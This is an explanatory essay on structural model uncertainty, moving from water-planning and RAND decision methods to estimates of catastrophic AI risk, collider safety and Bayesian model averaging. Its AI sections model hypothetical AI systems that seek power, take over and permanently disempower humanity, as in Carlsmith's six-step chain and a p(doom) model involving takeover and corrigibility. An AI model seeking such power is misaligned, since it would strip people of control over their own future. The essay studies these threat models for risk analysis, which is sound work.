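# Structural model uncertainty in estimates of risk from advanced AI

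## What structural uncertainty is and how analysts respond to it

Structural model uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of a model rather than the numbers that go into it. In work on advanced AI, it affects any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe or the date by which AI systems will do most AI research. There is no long record of such events to count, so the estimate has to come from a model, even if that model is only a rough chain of steps in someone's head or a curve that extends recent progress. Two people can agree on every number their models share and still reach very different estimates because one model has an extra step or a steeper kind of curve.

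Water planners, climate scientists and military analysts were already dealing with structural uncertainty decades ago, and most of the methods for handling it come from their work.

### Parameters and structure

A model is a simplified description of which quantities matter in a system and how they affect one another. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) uses the word for anything from a diagram of boxes and lines to a computer program. A model's parameters are its constants. Modellers look some of them up, set others by judgement, and calibrate the rest by adjusting them until the model's output matches past data. A model's structure consists of the system's boundary, the variables inside it, which variables affect which others, and the equations that describe those effects.

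A town might want to know whether its reservoir will run dry in the next thirty years. The usual model treats each year's inflow as a random draw from the distribution behind the past records. Its parameters are the average inflow and the variation from year to year, which the town can estimate only roughly from sixty years of records. This is parameter uncertainty, and more years of the same kind would reduce it. But the climate may be changing, so that inflow drifts downward or dry years start to cluster. Inflow would then have no fixed distribution and no single average. The town faces structural uncertainty because it does not know whether a model with a constant average is the right kind of model at all.

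The line between structural and parameter uncertainty is blurry. An analyst can add a parameter for yearly drift to a model, and setting it to zero gives the original model. *Model Structural Inference using Local Dynamic Operators* (2018) generalizes this approach by treating different models as different points in one parameter space, so that the standard tools for parameters also apply to structure. This works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of. Walker and colleagues point out that structural uncertainty also covers the case where none of the proposed models adequately describes the system, and adding a drift parameter does not help in that case.

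### Why more runs of one model do not help

Suppose the town runs its constant-average model ten thousand times, with a slightly different average and variability each time, and the reservoir runs dry in 2% of the runs. A million runs would estimate that 2% more precisely, but they could not show whether the average is really constant, because it is constant in every run. Widening the input ranges would add runs in which inflow is low throughout, but none in which it starts out normal and then falls, and a plan that copes with a steady shortage may cope badly with a growing one. As Walker and colleagues put it, analysts who consider only statistical ranges implicitly assume that the model's relationships describe the real ones reasonably well.

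Projections from the 1970s of US energy use in 2000 illustrate structural uncertainty. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), describes how forecasters relied on a century of data that suggested a straight-line relationship between national output and energy use. They extended the line and drew a band of uncertainty around it, and nearly all of their projections were much too high. After the 1973 oil shock, new technology, policy and habits made the economy far more energy-efficient, and the old relationship stopped holding. A band twice as wide might have included the true figure, but only by luck, because it would still have been drawn around the wrong line.

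Fitting a model to more data can even make the problem worse. Calibration that ignores errors in the model's form can lead to "biased, overconfident uncertainties", according to *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025). Fitting can change only the parameters, so it adjusts them to compensate for those errors. If the town's inflow has been falling for twenty years, a model that assumes a constant average will give an estimate between the old level and the new one. That estimate is too high for the future, but sixty years of data make it look precise.

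One way to detect a wrong structure is to fit the same model separately to two data sets. If no single value of a parameter suits both, something in the structure must be wrong. Golaz, Larson and colleagues applied this technique to a cloud model in 2007, and *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017) describes it. The town could try it with the first thirty years of its records and the last thirty. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) presents a related method, which counts a mismatch with observations as structural error if it remains under every parameter setting after allowance for the other known uncertainties. The method then leaves those observations out of the fitting, so that the parameters are not adjusted to compensate for the error. Both techniques need observations of the system in question, so they are of little use where the event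 has never happened.

### Deep uncertainty and the two orders of analysis

Much of the work on decisions in this situation comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers lack, or disagree about, either a model of what their actions would lead to or the probabilities of what may happen. Kalra and colleagues add disagreement about how to value the outcomes, as do RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* and the DMDU Society, the field's professional association. The narrower definition is enough for questions about a model's form, because the addition concerns what people want. A group whose members disagree about the model faces deep uncertainty even though each member may be quite confident in their own.

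Giving every outcome the same probability does not avoid structural uncertainty, because the analyst still has to choose which outcomes to list. Some readers doubt that the category is needed, and a commenter on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why someone who cannot do better than assign 1/n to each of n outcomes should not use those probabilities. Kalra and colleagues themselves call equal probabilities defensible when there is no further information, but the probabilities change with the list. If the town lists "past pattern" and "changed climate", each gets one half. If it splits the changed climate into "drier" and "wetter", the past pattern drops to one third, though nobody has learned anything about the weather.

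In traditional analysis, which Kalra and colleagues call "agree on assumptions", the analyst first settles the model and the probabilities, then ranks the options and may check how sensitive the ranking is to those assumptions. Their example is a $20 billion system to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes. If such a storm comes once in 500 years and future benefits are discounted at 3% a year, the expected benefit is about $6 billion, so the system is not worth building. If climate change and sinking land make such floods five times as likely over the century, the benefit rises to $23 billion and the system is worth building. Adding a higher estimate of flood damage raises the benefit to $46 billion. Supporters and opponents of the system therefore have reason to fight over the assumptions, and Kalra and colleagues warn of this kind of gridlock.

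In "agree on decisions" analysis, analysts start with a plan, test it under many sets of assumptions without first settling which are likely, and look for the conditions under which it fails. The parties then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different plan. They still have to judge probabilities, but later and for fewer conditions.

The two orders gave opposite answers in 2007, when the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack, so they concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 inputs, including this payment, which ranged from nothing to all of the uninsured losses. Lempert and colleagues report that the guarantee saved taxpayers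 money over a very wide range of cases, and that the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any level of payment other than zero. The disagreement was formally about one number, but setting that number to zero removes a whole causal path, from an attack through Congress to the taxpayer, so the case is closer to a structural error than it first appears. Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but this is RAND's assessment of its own work.

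Reversing the order still leaves analysts dependent on models. The thousands of cases all came from one simulation, so none of them could include a mechanism that its builders left out. Lempert and colleagues also grant that predicting first works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial.

### Model averaging, scenario discovery and robust decision making

Model averaging combines the predictions of several models into one, weighting each model by how credible or accurate the analyst judges it to be. Kalra and colleagues sketch a case with a one-third chance that category 5 hurricanes stay as rare as they are and a two-thirds chance that they become five times as frequent by 2100. With those weights, the $6 billion and $23 billion above give an expected benefit of about $17 billion, just short of the cost. The result is easy to use, but it hides the fact that building is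 worthwhile under one climate assumption and not under the other. Kalra and colleagues see no strong method for setting such weights, and they add that climate models share flaws, so the spread between them is a poor measure of the real uncertainty.

Scenario discovery starts with a plan, a definition of failure and a large set of simulated futures, each of which is one complete set of assumptions. A search algorithm then looks for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds. For the town, the output might be "the plan fails when inflow drops by more than a fifth and the population grows faster than forecast". In the insurance case, the search identified two of the 17 inputs, the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress pays. The result describes the conditions in which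 the plan tends to fail but doesn't give their probability.

Scenario discovery is usually one step in a larger procedure called robust decision making (RDM). The inputs are the parties' goals, some candidate strategies, a list of uncertainties and a simulation that connects them. Analysts test the strategies against many futures, find where they fail, revise them and test again. The result is a strategy that does acceptably over a wide range of futures, and a record of the conditions in which it still fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. A comparison of RDM with model averaging therefore has to account for the fact that RDM produces a plan while model averaging produces a forecast.

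### Expected loss and regret

To compare options, analysts need a measure of how badly each one does. Suppose the town can keep its reservoir as it is or enlarge it, and the total costs of building and water shortages, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Loss | Inflow follows past records | Inflow declines |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir | 0 | 100 |
| Enlarge it | 30 | 40 |

Expected loss is the average of an option's losses, weighted by the probability of each future. For a strategy s and futures f,

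EL(s) = Σ p(f) × L(s, f),

where L is the loss, p the probability, and the sum runs over all the futures. If the town puts the chance of decline at 20%, keeping the reservoir has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20, and enlarging it has 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32. At 50% the figures are 50 and 35, and the ranking flips. The break-even point is one in three. The probability here is the probability that one account of the climate is right and the other wrong, which is exactly what the town finds hard to judge.

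Regret measures how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there:

R(s, f) = L(s, f) − (smallest loss that any available strategy has in f).

If past records hold, keeping the reservoir as it is gives the lowest loss, 0. If inflow declines, enlarging it gives the lowest loss, 40. The regret for each choice is its loss minus the lowest loss in the same scenario.

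| Regret | Inflow follows past records | Inflow declines |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir | 0 | 60 |
| Enlarge it | 30 | 0 |

The table contains no probabilities. At worst, a town that enlarges spends 30 million unnecessarily, while a town that does not could end up 60 million worse off than if it had. Whether this comparison is enough to justify enlarging depends on which of several decision rules the town uses.

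Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which options are compared. Adding a pipeline that loses 60 if records hold and 10 if inflow declines raises the regret of enlarging the reservoir in a decline from 0 to 30, even though the enlarged reservoir's own losses stay the same.

### Why advanced AI makes the problem acute

The town has sixty years of inflow records, but analysts of AI risk have no series of catastrophes, or of near misses on that scale, to split in half and fit twice. The evidence they do have becomes outdated quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of the technology, and notes that most risk management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems. The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than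 100 experts, called the overall trajectory of these systems "deeply uncertain" (reported in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). The paths to 2030 it considers include a slowdown or plateau (summarized in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2026). A model in which progress levels off has a different structure from one in which it keeps rising, yet both can fit the same recent data.

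Estimates of the risk also differ widely. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, differ from specialists by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk from AI, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The same paper reports that 241 language models, answering a survey question on that risk, gave a median estimate of 10.0%. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. This narrower spread does not mean the uncertainty has shrunk, because language models learn from heavily overlapping text and, like the climate models, may share the same errors.

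People disagree about the reasoning behind AI risk estimates as well as the numbers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. The sample is one podcast's guests, and the method fills in premises that speakers left unstated, so the exact proportions deserve some caution. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried, so part of the disagreement may instead come from people who have never considered the other side's model.

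Still, the individual arguments that Koçak and colleagues lay out look very much like rival structures. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is optimistic about the risk, expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks lasting control of superintelligent AI is impossible, holds that safety would require software with no bugs for a century or more, and that a failure would allow no second try. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what the technology can do now. But LeCun's account includes a loop in which failures lead to repairs, which Yampolskiy's lacks for the failure that matters most, so adjusting the probabilities in one account would not turn it into the other.

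## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

LeCun and Yampolskiy described their models of AI risk in conversation, so other people have had to work out the steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, wrote out his six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a probability on each. He estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with disastrous results. The estimate is now old, but the arguments it prompted show how much an estimate can depend on the structure of the model behind it.

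### The six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, whether or not it causes extinction.

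Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
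| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying in this way is exact even if the events are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it.

Steps 3 and 5 lower the product most. At step 3, Carlsmith expects developers to find it hard to control what their systems aim for, but he also expects testing to expose many problems before deployment, and liability and regulation to make companies wary of systems they are unsure about. At step 5, he notes that $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human control, and that the world might respond effectively before reaching that point.

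Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. His low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to above 10%, without giving new values for the steps. Modest changes to the steps would be enough for such an increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five brings the product to 12%. A reader who now considers the first two steps settled, and keeps the other four numbers, gets 9.9%.

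### Ranges in place of single numbers

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, searched that forum and the related site LessWrong for models of AI risk that gave a probability for each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates reported finding eleven: Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it that changed its probabilities but not its structure.

Bates was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted estimates of the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence. So Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step and added a new one, that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. Forty-two readers of three online communities then estimated the probability of each of the six steps. Their average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to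 18.7%.

But the answers to some questions varied enormously. To reflect this in the result, Bates used a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humanity sees no sign of aliens. A computer picks a random respondent's answer to the first question, then a random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The headline figure, 1.6%, is an average of all 5,000.

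That is more than 90% below 18.7%, a drop Bates attributed to uncertainty. Bates argued that high and low answers to a step do not cancel out. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step cannot raise that product, even at 100%.

This is a good description of a typical draw, but the mean behaves differently. Suppose a chain has just two steps, and each is either 10% or 90% likely, with even odds and independently of the other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, exactly what two steps at a flat 50% would give. For independent quantities X and Y this always holds:

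E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E stands for the mean. Widening the range of a step without moving its mean leaves the mean of the product where it was. The median does fall, here from 25% to 9%, because one large product balances three small ones.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, not an arithmetic mean or a median. To calculate it, one converts each of the n probabilities p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 12.5% in the two-step example. In the survey, the whole fall comes from which average is used and the stage at which it is applied. The figures in the middle two rows come from Bates's exchanges with readers in the essay's comments.

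| Calculation on the same survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean for each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the ordinary mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The two middle rows agree, as expected from the formula. The outer rows differ because the geometric mean of odds tends to be higher than the ordinary mean when most values are over 50%, as they are for the separate steps, and lower when most are under 50%, as they are for the products. Using it therefore raised the starting figure and lowered the final one. The median lies between 1.6% and 3%.

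The ordinary mean is the right summary for anyone who needs a single probability to act on. About one in twenty of the simulated worlds has a risk of at least 50%. If we might really be living in one of those worlds, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the 1.6% given by the geometric mean of odds. Several commenters made versions of this objection. The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way of pooling different people's forecasts of one event. Bates preferred it partly for that reason, but accepted that there was also a case for the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates removed outliers at a reader's suggestion, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

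The essay's broader point, that the spread matters as well as the average, is more convincing. Bates compared the situation to buying a house with a 50% yearly risk of fire if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% risk if someone else did. The average is not much use to the owner, who should find out who did the wiring. For AI, this is a reason to look for evidence that distinguishes high-risk worlds from low-risk ones before planning for a medium risk.

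### Steps that rise and fall together

The random draws also treat errors in the estimates for different steps as independent, an assumption the original chain does not make. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the events, but not between these errors. If AI systems turn out to be harder to control than expected, that alone could make steps 3, 4 and 5 all more likely than Carlsmith thought.

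In that case the formula needs another term:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. If the two steps that are each either 10% or 90% likely are always both low or both high, the possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. With six such steps, the mean rises from under 2% to about 27%, even though the average probability of each step is still 50%.

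A similar effect appears in the survey. Picking each answer from a random respondent breaks any link between one person's answers. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, again in reply to a commenter, the ordinary mean nearly doubled, from just under 10% for the shuffled draws to about 17%. The geometric mean of odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers make the comparison inexact. Bates's essay calls the method "incredibly brittle" to correlation, but Bates did not think the difference was large enough to invalidate the result when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

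Whether to keep the correlation depends on where it comes from. If some people give high answers to everything because they are gloomy, shuffling would remove a bias. But if answers move together because the difficulty of controlling AI affects several steps, shuffling discards information about those steps. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Carlsmith had a related problem when he sampled from ranges for his own steps. Sampling narrowed his 1%–40% spread, but he noted that it missed some kinds of correlation.

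### More than one route

All of these calculations assume a chain in which every step has to go wrong. One commenter objected that Bates had treated this structure as fixed, that it already favours low estimates, and that the same survey built around many alternative paths to disaster would have produced far higher but equally unreliable ones. Bates agreed that the essay dealt only with parameter uncertainty, and that the risk from AI of all kinds is substantially higher than 1.6%, but did not accept that a better structure would necessarily raise the answer to the contest's question. If it assigned a higher probability to deliberate misuse of AI, for instance, some catastrophes would no longer count as a loss of control.

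The arithmetic of alternative routes is simple. If there are n independent routes to catastrophe, each with probability p, the chance that at least one of them leads there is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Two independent routes to catastrophe at 5% each give a total probability of 9.75%, and three give 14.3%. With two routes, the total would be 10% if they could never both happen and 5% if they always happened together. Positive correlation between alternative routes therefore lowers the estimate, whereas positive correlation between the steps of a chain raises it.

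Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. It leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power or has bad aims but does not seek power. He describes the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like that.

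More recent models build extra routes in. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts with two shared steps, the arrival of transformative AI (p₁) and an AI takeover (p₂), and then splits:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₃ is the chance of one fatal failure after the takeover, and p₄ is the chance of a second if the first does not occur. People come through a takeover safely only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning open to correction. If every probability is set to 50% for illustration, the first path gives 12.5% and both together give 18.75%. The second path adds less than an independent path would, because both paths need the same first two steps. Adding more branches after these steps could not raise the total above p₁p₂, which is 25% in this example.

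*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the risk according to whether a particular large-scale catastrophe happens along the way. If E is a permanent existential outcome and C is that catastrophe, the total risk is P(E and C) + P(E and not C). The second term covers outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control with no single disaster. A model that omits this term in effect sets it to zero. Carlsmith's fourth step requires a trillion dollars of damage, so it similarly excludes a loss of control that never causes that much damage.

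*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead builds its model from layers of protection. The model somewhat resembles the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which every layer of defence has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no reason to favour either outcome, the probability of doom in this model is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. For example, two independent layers that each fail half the time will both fail 25% of the time, but if the same weakness causes every failure, both will fail 50% of the time.

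A different structure can also lower an estimate. In a later essay, Bates used the same survey but turned the chain of steps into a race. An out-of-control AI must cause a catastrophe before researchers solve alignment and before an unrelated disaster happens. With the average probabilities of the steps held fixed, the estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of the lost probability shifted to other bad outcomes, such as nuclear war. The race also assumes that researchers solve alignment once and completely. The risk fell further when Bates assumed that a reliable test for unsafe systems could also prevent catastrophe.

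### Whether long chains push estimates down

The claim that a chain leans towards low answers predates the commenter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, criticised this style of argument in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* and recommended that nobody use it. His main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six "stages of doom" before Trump won it.

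Yudkowsky's first complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people do not condition properly. To judge the chance of Trump winning enough delegates in the spring, a forecaster has to imagine that he has already won through the winter and revise their beliefs about him accordingly. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had kept his original view of the race. He thought that even people who know the rule find it hard to revise their beliefs enough in response to a hypothetical event.

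The second complaint is that people who have learned to distrust confident forecasts will hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 95%. This matters because ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, while ten at 95% multiply to 60%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of prediction markets in late March 2016, which had Trump at about 75% to win the Republican nomination. This implied roughly an 80% chance that he would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention, and both figures would have sounded overconfident to many people. A forecaster who refuses to give numbers this high can bring any probability close to zero by adding stages. The last complaint is that the conclusion may be true even if one of the stages fails, which is the problem of alternative routes again.

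Carlsmith listed all three problems before multiplying the probabilities. His defence is that some outcomes require many things to happen, and that estimating an outcome's probability directly can hide those requirements. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better. As a partial check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave this result little weight because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

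The survey offers a somewhat better test, because Bates also asked respondents for the overall risk directly. The average direct answer was 23.2%, against 18.7% for the product of the steps. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The product was therefore lower by about a fifth in the whole group and a quarter among the experts. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in this direction, but the product is still far from zero. Some of the gap may not be due to bias, since a direct answer can include routes to catastrophe that the six questions leave out.

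In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. He has also argued for reversing the structure, so that catastrophe is the default and several things have to go right to prevent it. If there are six such things, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 26%. With this structure, a reluctance to assign high probabilities would exaggerate the danger. Carlsmith did try rewording his premises as claims that things will be fine, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But his rewording kept the original structure, in which the failure of any one of the six steps toward catastrophe is enough to prevent it.

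## Averaging over models in collider safety and AI forecasting

A reader who cannot decide between Carlsmith's structure and Soares's might give some weight to both. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out a simple version of this approach in *Probing the Improbable*, using the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as their example. CERN was about to start the collider, which would smash particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine, and some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The latest safety analysis had found no significant risk, and Ord and colleagues asked how far anyone should trust such a conclusion.

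### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report can give only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which brings the total to about a thousand times the report's figure.

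Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a smaller figure in the report would barely reduce it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC during a conference. Using that figure with the same two guesses about flaws, the total risk would still be one in a million.

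With the same two guesses, the correction only lowers an estimate of 5%, such as Carlsmith's, to 4.995%. Those guesses seem too small for an argument about the future of AI. If there is instead a one in five chance that the argument is unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate is 4.2%. If the risk in that case is 20%, the estimate is 8%, and if it is the 74% implied by Soares's reversed structure, with six hurdles at 80% each, the estimate is about 19%. That is less than four times the original 5%. The collider estimate rose a thousandfold, but by far fewer percentage points.

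If a very low risk estimate is wrong, it is almost certainly too low, because almost any other value would be higher, whereas a mistaken estimate of 5% could be too high or too low.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues found the usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty too crude for judging P(A), because it leaves out errors in the background science and plain slips in arithmetic. They split an argument into its theory (T), the model that applies the theory to the case at hand (M), and the calculations (C). An argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

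P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The formula assumes that slips in calculation are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are right.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory. He based it on the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 was a failure of modelling. Its designers understood the physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error in calculation led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

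To estimate how often such failures occur, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in 1–2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription. These figures make one in a thousand a reasonable guess, but none of them comes from risk assessments in physics, where error rates may be lower.

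More direct evidence comes from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State. One fear was that it would produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. An influential analysis used a chain of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the stated risk.

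The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not already destroyed the Earth or visible stars in similar collisions. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can observe only a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. This example supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts can easily miss a flaw, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

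Analysts can shrink the second term by adding independent arguments. The main LHC analysis, by Giddings and Mangano, made three. First, several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced dangerous ones. Third, if black holes could be both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

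If each layer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But if a single mistake in the shared physics would make all three fail, and the chance of that mistake is 1 in 10,000, adding more layers that rely on the same physics could not bring the chance of failure below 1 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis should not be treated as final. For illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, this requires P(X | not A) × P(not A) to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought it bold to assume that without a supporting argument. The LHC has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but this doesn't show how small the risk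 was, since survival would be almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

### Where the last term comes from

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues themselves say that nobody has much idea what it should be, yet their main result depends on it. If the reader in the first example had guessed one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the corrected risk would have been two in a billion, only double the report's figure. Finding a flaw in the safety argument removes a reason to think the collider is safe without providing evidence that it is dangerous.

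Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes a broader objection of this kind. Some writers on the long-term future assign a modest probability to an outcome with enormous stakes, then argue from the size of the stakes. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent such outcomes, for instance a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He argues that most of these claims contradict one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who assigns a larger one should have to argue for it. The same demand would apply to a one in a thousand chance that a flawed physics paper has missed a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

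Ord and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the destruction of the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. Physicists had at least discussed in print a mechanism for disaster from black holes at the LHC. In a comment on Thorstad's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell added that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to derive contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

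These replies justify using a rough number, but not any particular one. Leaving the term out amounts to setting it at zero, which is hard to defend. The example probably supports only a range, from about two in a billion to one in a million, and whether the machine should run may depend on where in that range the risk lies. This is less of a problem for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes, the probabilities that people claim are far from tiny. A 5% estimate deserves attention whatever one thinks about the last term.

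### Bayesian model averaging

Ord and colleagues' formula is an average of two models, one of which is blank. If an analyst can write down all the candidates, Bayesian model averaging gives a rule for weighting them. The weight of each model is proportional to its prior probability, meaning how credible it seemed before the data, times its marginal likelihood, the probability it gave to the data that then appeared:

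weight of model k = p(Mₖ) × p(y | Mₖ) / Σ p(Mⱼ) × p(y | Mⱼ),

where y is the data and the sum runs over all the models. The combined forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts.

Suppose two models of some disaster seem equally credible at first, and the data are three times as probable under one as under the other. Their weights are 75% and 25%. If the favoured model puts the risk at 1% and the other at 20%, the average is

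0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%.

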